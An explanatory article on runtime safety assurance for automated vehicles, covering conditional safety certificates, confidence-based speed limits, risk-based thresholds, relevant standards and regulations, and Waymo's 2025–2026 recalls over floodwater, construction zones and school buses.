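Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the detector more images of a person before the car reaches them, but it is the wrong response when the danger doesn't depend on stopping distance. In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi needed to stop at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published from Waymo's submission, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed.

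Some automated cars hand control back to a driver, which a driverless car can't do. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) notes that many engineers doubt this fallback, because the car's perception may not look far enough ahead to give drivers time to understand the situation.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Other traffic can hit a car stopped in a motorway lane, and pulling over requires working perception to find a clear space. Engineers also lack an agreed measure of how much risk is acceptable during such a manoeuvre. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* reports that experts at a 2024 seminar saw a need for a common understanding of acceptable risk when a car leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

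### Conditional safety certificates

Engineers can decide before deployment what the car may do under each set of conditions. A *conditional safety certificate* (ConSert) lists several guarantees and states what must be true for each one to hold. Some conditions are demands on other systems, and others are *runtime evidence*, which the vehicle checks itself. Safety experts review the whole certificate in advance, so the vehicle only has to evaluate yes-or-no conditions and select the best guarantee that still holds.

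*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the first truck, and software controls the speed of the second.

| Guarantee of the second truck | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Safe at a short distance | Radio delay under 300 milliseconds, own speed measurement working, first truck's reported speed at most 2 km/h too high |
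| Safe at a longer distance | The same, but reported speed at most 4 km/h too high |
| No safe platooning | Neither set of conditions holds |

The first truck can guarantee that its speed error stays within 2 km/h only while it measures its speed in two ways, from the wheels and from the engine. If the wheel measurement fails, it can still guarantee an error within 4 km/h, and the second truck drops back instead of leaving the platoon. At 80 km/h, if the first truck can brake at up to 9.81 m/s², the larger error adds only about 1.2 metres to the safe distance.

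This approach avoids the implausible results that confidence formulas can produce, because nobody calculates a confidence figure on the road. But it covers only the variants that engineers foresaw, and Reich and colleagues require each runtime monitor to meet the same integrity level as the hazard it guards against. For the trucks this is ASIL D, the strictest class in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by faults. A check on wheel sensors can plausibly meet that level, but the perception monitors tested on recorded driving fall far short of it.

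### Three speed limits for one detector

A certificate for a pedestrian detector could set the car's top speed. A car that travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes at a rate *b* needs this distance to stop:

distance = v × t + v² / (2b)

The table uses a reaction time of half a second, with braking at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a slippery one. The last column gives the range over which the detector has to work.

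| Speed limit | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, slippery | Required detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h | 48 m | 73 m | 50 m |
| 50 km/h | 26 m | 39 m | 30 m |
| 30 km/h | 11 m | 16 m | 15 m |

The safety case then needs three claims, one each for ranges of 50, 30 and 15 metres. Each claim is that the detector misses at most 7% of people at every distance up to that range. The car may use a speed limit only if momentary confidence in the matching claim is at least 0.95. The confidence figures below are invented.

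| Conditions | Up to 50 m | Up to 30 m | Up to 15 m | Result on a dry road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 70 km/h |
| Light fog | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 50 km/h |
| Dense fog | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 30 km/h |
| Dense fog and a dirty lens | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Stop safely |

Each speed limit is based on a distance. Reducing speed in proportion to confidence would lack this justification, because a drop in confidence from 0.96 to 0.80 doesn't show how fast the car can safely go. On a slippery road, every limit drops a step, so the 50-metre claim supports only 50 km/h, the 30-metre claim supports 30 km/h, and the 15-metre claim supports none of the three speeds. The certificate therefore needs runtime evidence about both the detector and the road's grip.

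The car also takes time to reach its new limit. If it enters light fog at 70 km/h and slows gently at 2 m/s², it travels about 46 metres at speeds its evidence doesn't support before it reaches 50 km/h. It should start to slow when visibility begins to fall, before confidence crosses the threshold.

### Dynamic risk management

The certificate describes what the car can do, but a capability that is adequate on an empty road may be inadequate outside a school. Schneider and colleagues propose a wider scheme, *dynamic risk management*, which estimates both the car's present capabilities and the risk of its present situation during operation. They suggest ConSerts for estimating the capabilities. The risk could be estimated with, for example, a Bayesian network that takes account of road layout, weather and how other road users might behave. The scheme uses both estimates to adjust limits such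 as the car's speed or following distance, then repeats the cycle.

The capability assessment would allow the car in light fog to drive at 50 km/h. If the risk assessment showed that children were likely to step out from between parked cars, the car would drive at 30 km/h instead.

Schneider and colleagues want to improve performance as well as safety. A car designed for the worst case has to drive all year as if the road were icy, whereas one that measures grip can drive faster when the road is dry. Driving faster is safe only if the measurement is right, so the scheme gives up some of the protection that worst-case assumptions provide against monitoring errors. They would therefore keep a simple, conventionally built last line of defence that is responsible for safety, though ideally the more sophisticated layers would make it almost unnecessary. They leave open whether anyone can make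 the AI-based layers as dependable as conventional software.

### Choosing the thresholds

The best response depends on how likely the detector is to be failing and on the cost of each response. Suppose continuing at full speed with a failed detector costs 1,000 units of harm on average. Slowing down costs 1 unit in delay and disruption and reduces the harm from a failed detector to 200. Stopping in the lane removes that harm but costs 50, mainly because of the risk of a rear-end collision. If *p* is the probability that the detector is failing, the expected costs are:

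continue: 1,000p

slow down: 1 + 200p

stop: 50

Slowing down is best when *p* is between about 0.1% and 24.5%, and stopping is best above that. On a motorway, where the penalty for stopping might be 150 units, the car should stop only if *p* exceeds 74.5%. With the monitor from the earlier example, whose alarms were real about 8% of the time, the car should respond to an alarm by slowing down and looking for more evidence.

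The 0.95 threshold for the speed limits can't be used directly in this calculation, because it applies to a claim about the miss rate, not to the chance that the detector is failing now. To justify 0.95, developers would have to estimate the harm at each speed if the claim is false.

If confidence hovers around a threshold, for example by alternating between 0.949 and 0.951, the car will keep braking and accelerating, which is uncomfortable and may confuse the driver behind. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using one threshold for slowing down and a higher one for speeding up again. The car could lower its speed limit as soon as confidence falls below 0.95 but raise it only after confidence has stayed above 0.97 for ten seconds. Schneider and colleagues observe that uncertainty estimates for single outputs are often so high that the car would react too often, and they point to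 methods that combine estimates from several time steps. But at 70 km/h, the car travels 19 metres during each second it spends collecting estimates.

Requiring a minimum amount of evidence before raising a limit makes sense. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 7% of people in dense fog, a fleet needs at least 42 independent encounters without a miss. Requiring that much evidence before lowering a limit would be dangerous, because a lack of data about dense fog is a reason to drive slowly, and one serious event can justify a restriction.

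### What standards and law require

UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Adler's *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* notes that the assurance case is the core concept of UL 4600. Under that standard, manufacturers should keep checking the case against safety performance indicators. ISO 21448, published in 2022, calls for a process to monitor vehicles in the field and respond to new hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument for the AI system and covers measures during operation.

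The United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance after deployment. The vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises the draft, which calls for a safety case and reports of critical and significant occurrences.

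The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. WAM reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but a UN official gave January 2027 in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026). The later date fits the six months countries have to object to a new regulation under the 1958 agreement. Manufacturers in late 2026 are therefore preparing for a regulation that is not yet in force.

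Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the goal that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and allows the government to suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. In the United States, no federal agency approves a safety case before a driverless car enters service. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. They also report certain crashes and must recall vehicles with a safety defect.

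None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for assurance confidence. UL 4600 requires thresholds for its indicators but doesn't prescribe their values, and ISO 21448 leaves developers to set and justify their own targets. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the UN drafts rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer that uses a threshold of 0.95 therefore has to justify that choice. Troubitsyna and colleagues list the need for metrics suitable for legislation among the field's most pressing problems, and call ISO 21448 "notoriously ambiguous" on the safety of machine learning.

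### Restrictions and recalls

Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) is a manufacturer's fastest response because it doesn't require knowing how to fix the fault. On the day one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from areas where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, and it was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

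A restriction can also end too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes because they either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and addressed the causes. The new software includes a degraded mode that slows the car when it detects it may be in a construction zone.

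### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The corresponding safety claim for a robotaxi is that it stays stopped until the bus turns off the signals. Road data contradicted this claim for Waymo's cars in autumn 2025.

The fault came from an August software release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September and which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after the update some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were blocking it and drove on. An argument that the existing feature was safe could have been correct until the update changed another part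 of the software. Monitoring the detector's scores would not have exposed the fault, because the cars had detected the bus and begun to yield.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, but engineers identified the cause only in October, while studying a rise in such events. They needed a suitable measure of exposure, and encounters with stopped school buses are a much better one than miles driven. The Austin school district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week, while NHTSA (2025) put the whole fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so Austin's violations would have looked negligible per mile.

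Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By then the school district had evidence that the problem continued. Its letter to Waymo (Austin ISD, 2025) lists 19 violations, five of them after Waymo said on 5 November that software updates had resolved the issue. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the update yet.

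The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asked whether the company would do so. Waymo refused and said it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Restricting operation would have covered causes that nobody had yet found, whereas the update could be relied on only for the known cause.

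NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had stopped and requested help when uncertain, but the help was wrong. A safety case that relies on remote assistance therefore needs evidence of how often the assistants make mistakes.

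On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the fix was complete. These later incidents contradict any claim that the update had solved the wider problem of passing school buses. They don't establish that the fix failed, because they may have other causes, and because the period since the fix was almost a year, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months.

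The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that its cars had received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure of violations because someone has to record each violation and the authorities have to act on it. Schools also close for much of the summer, so the cars encounter fewer school buses then. Cameras on the buses provide better evidence because they don't depend on the car's own perception.
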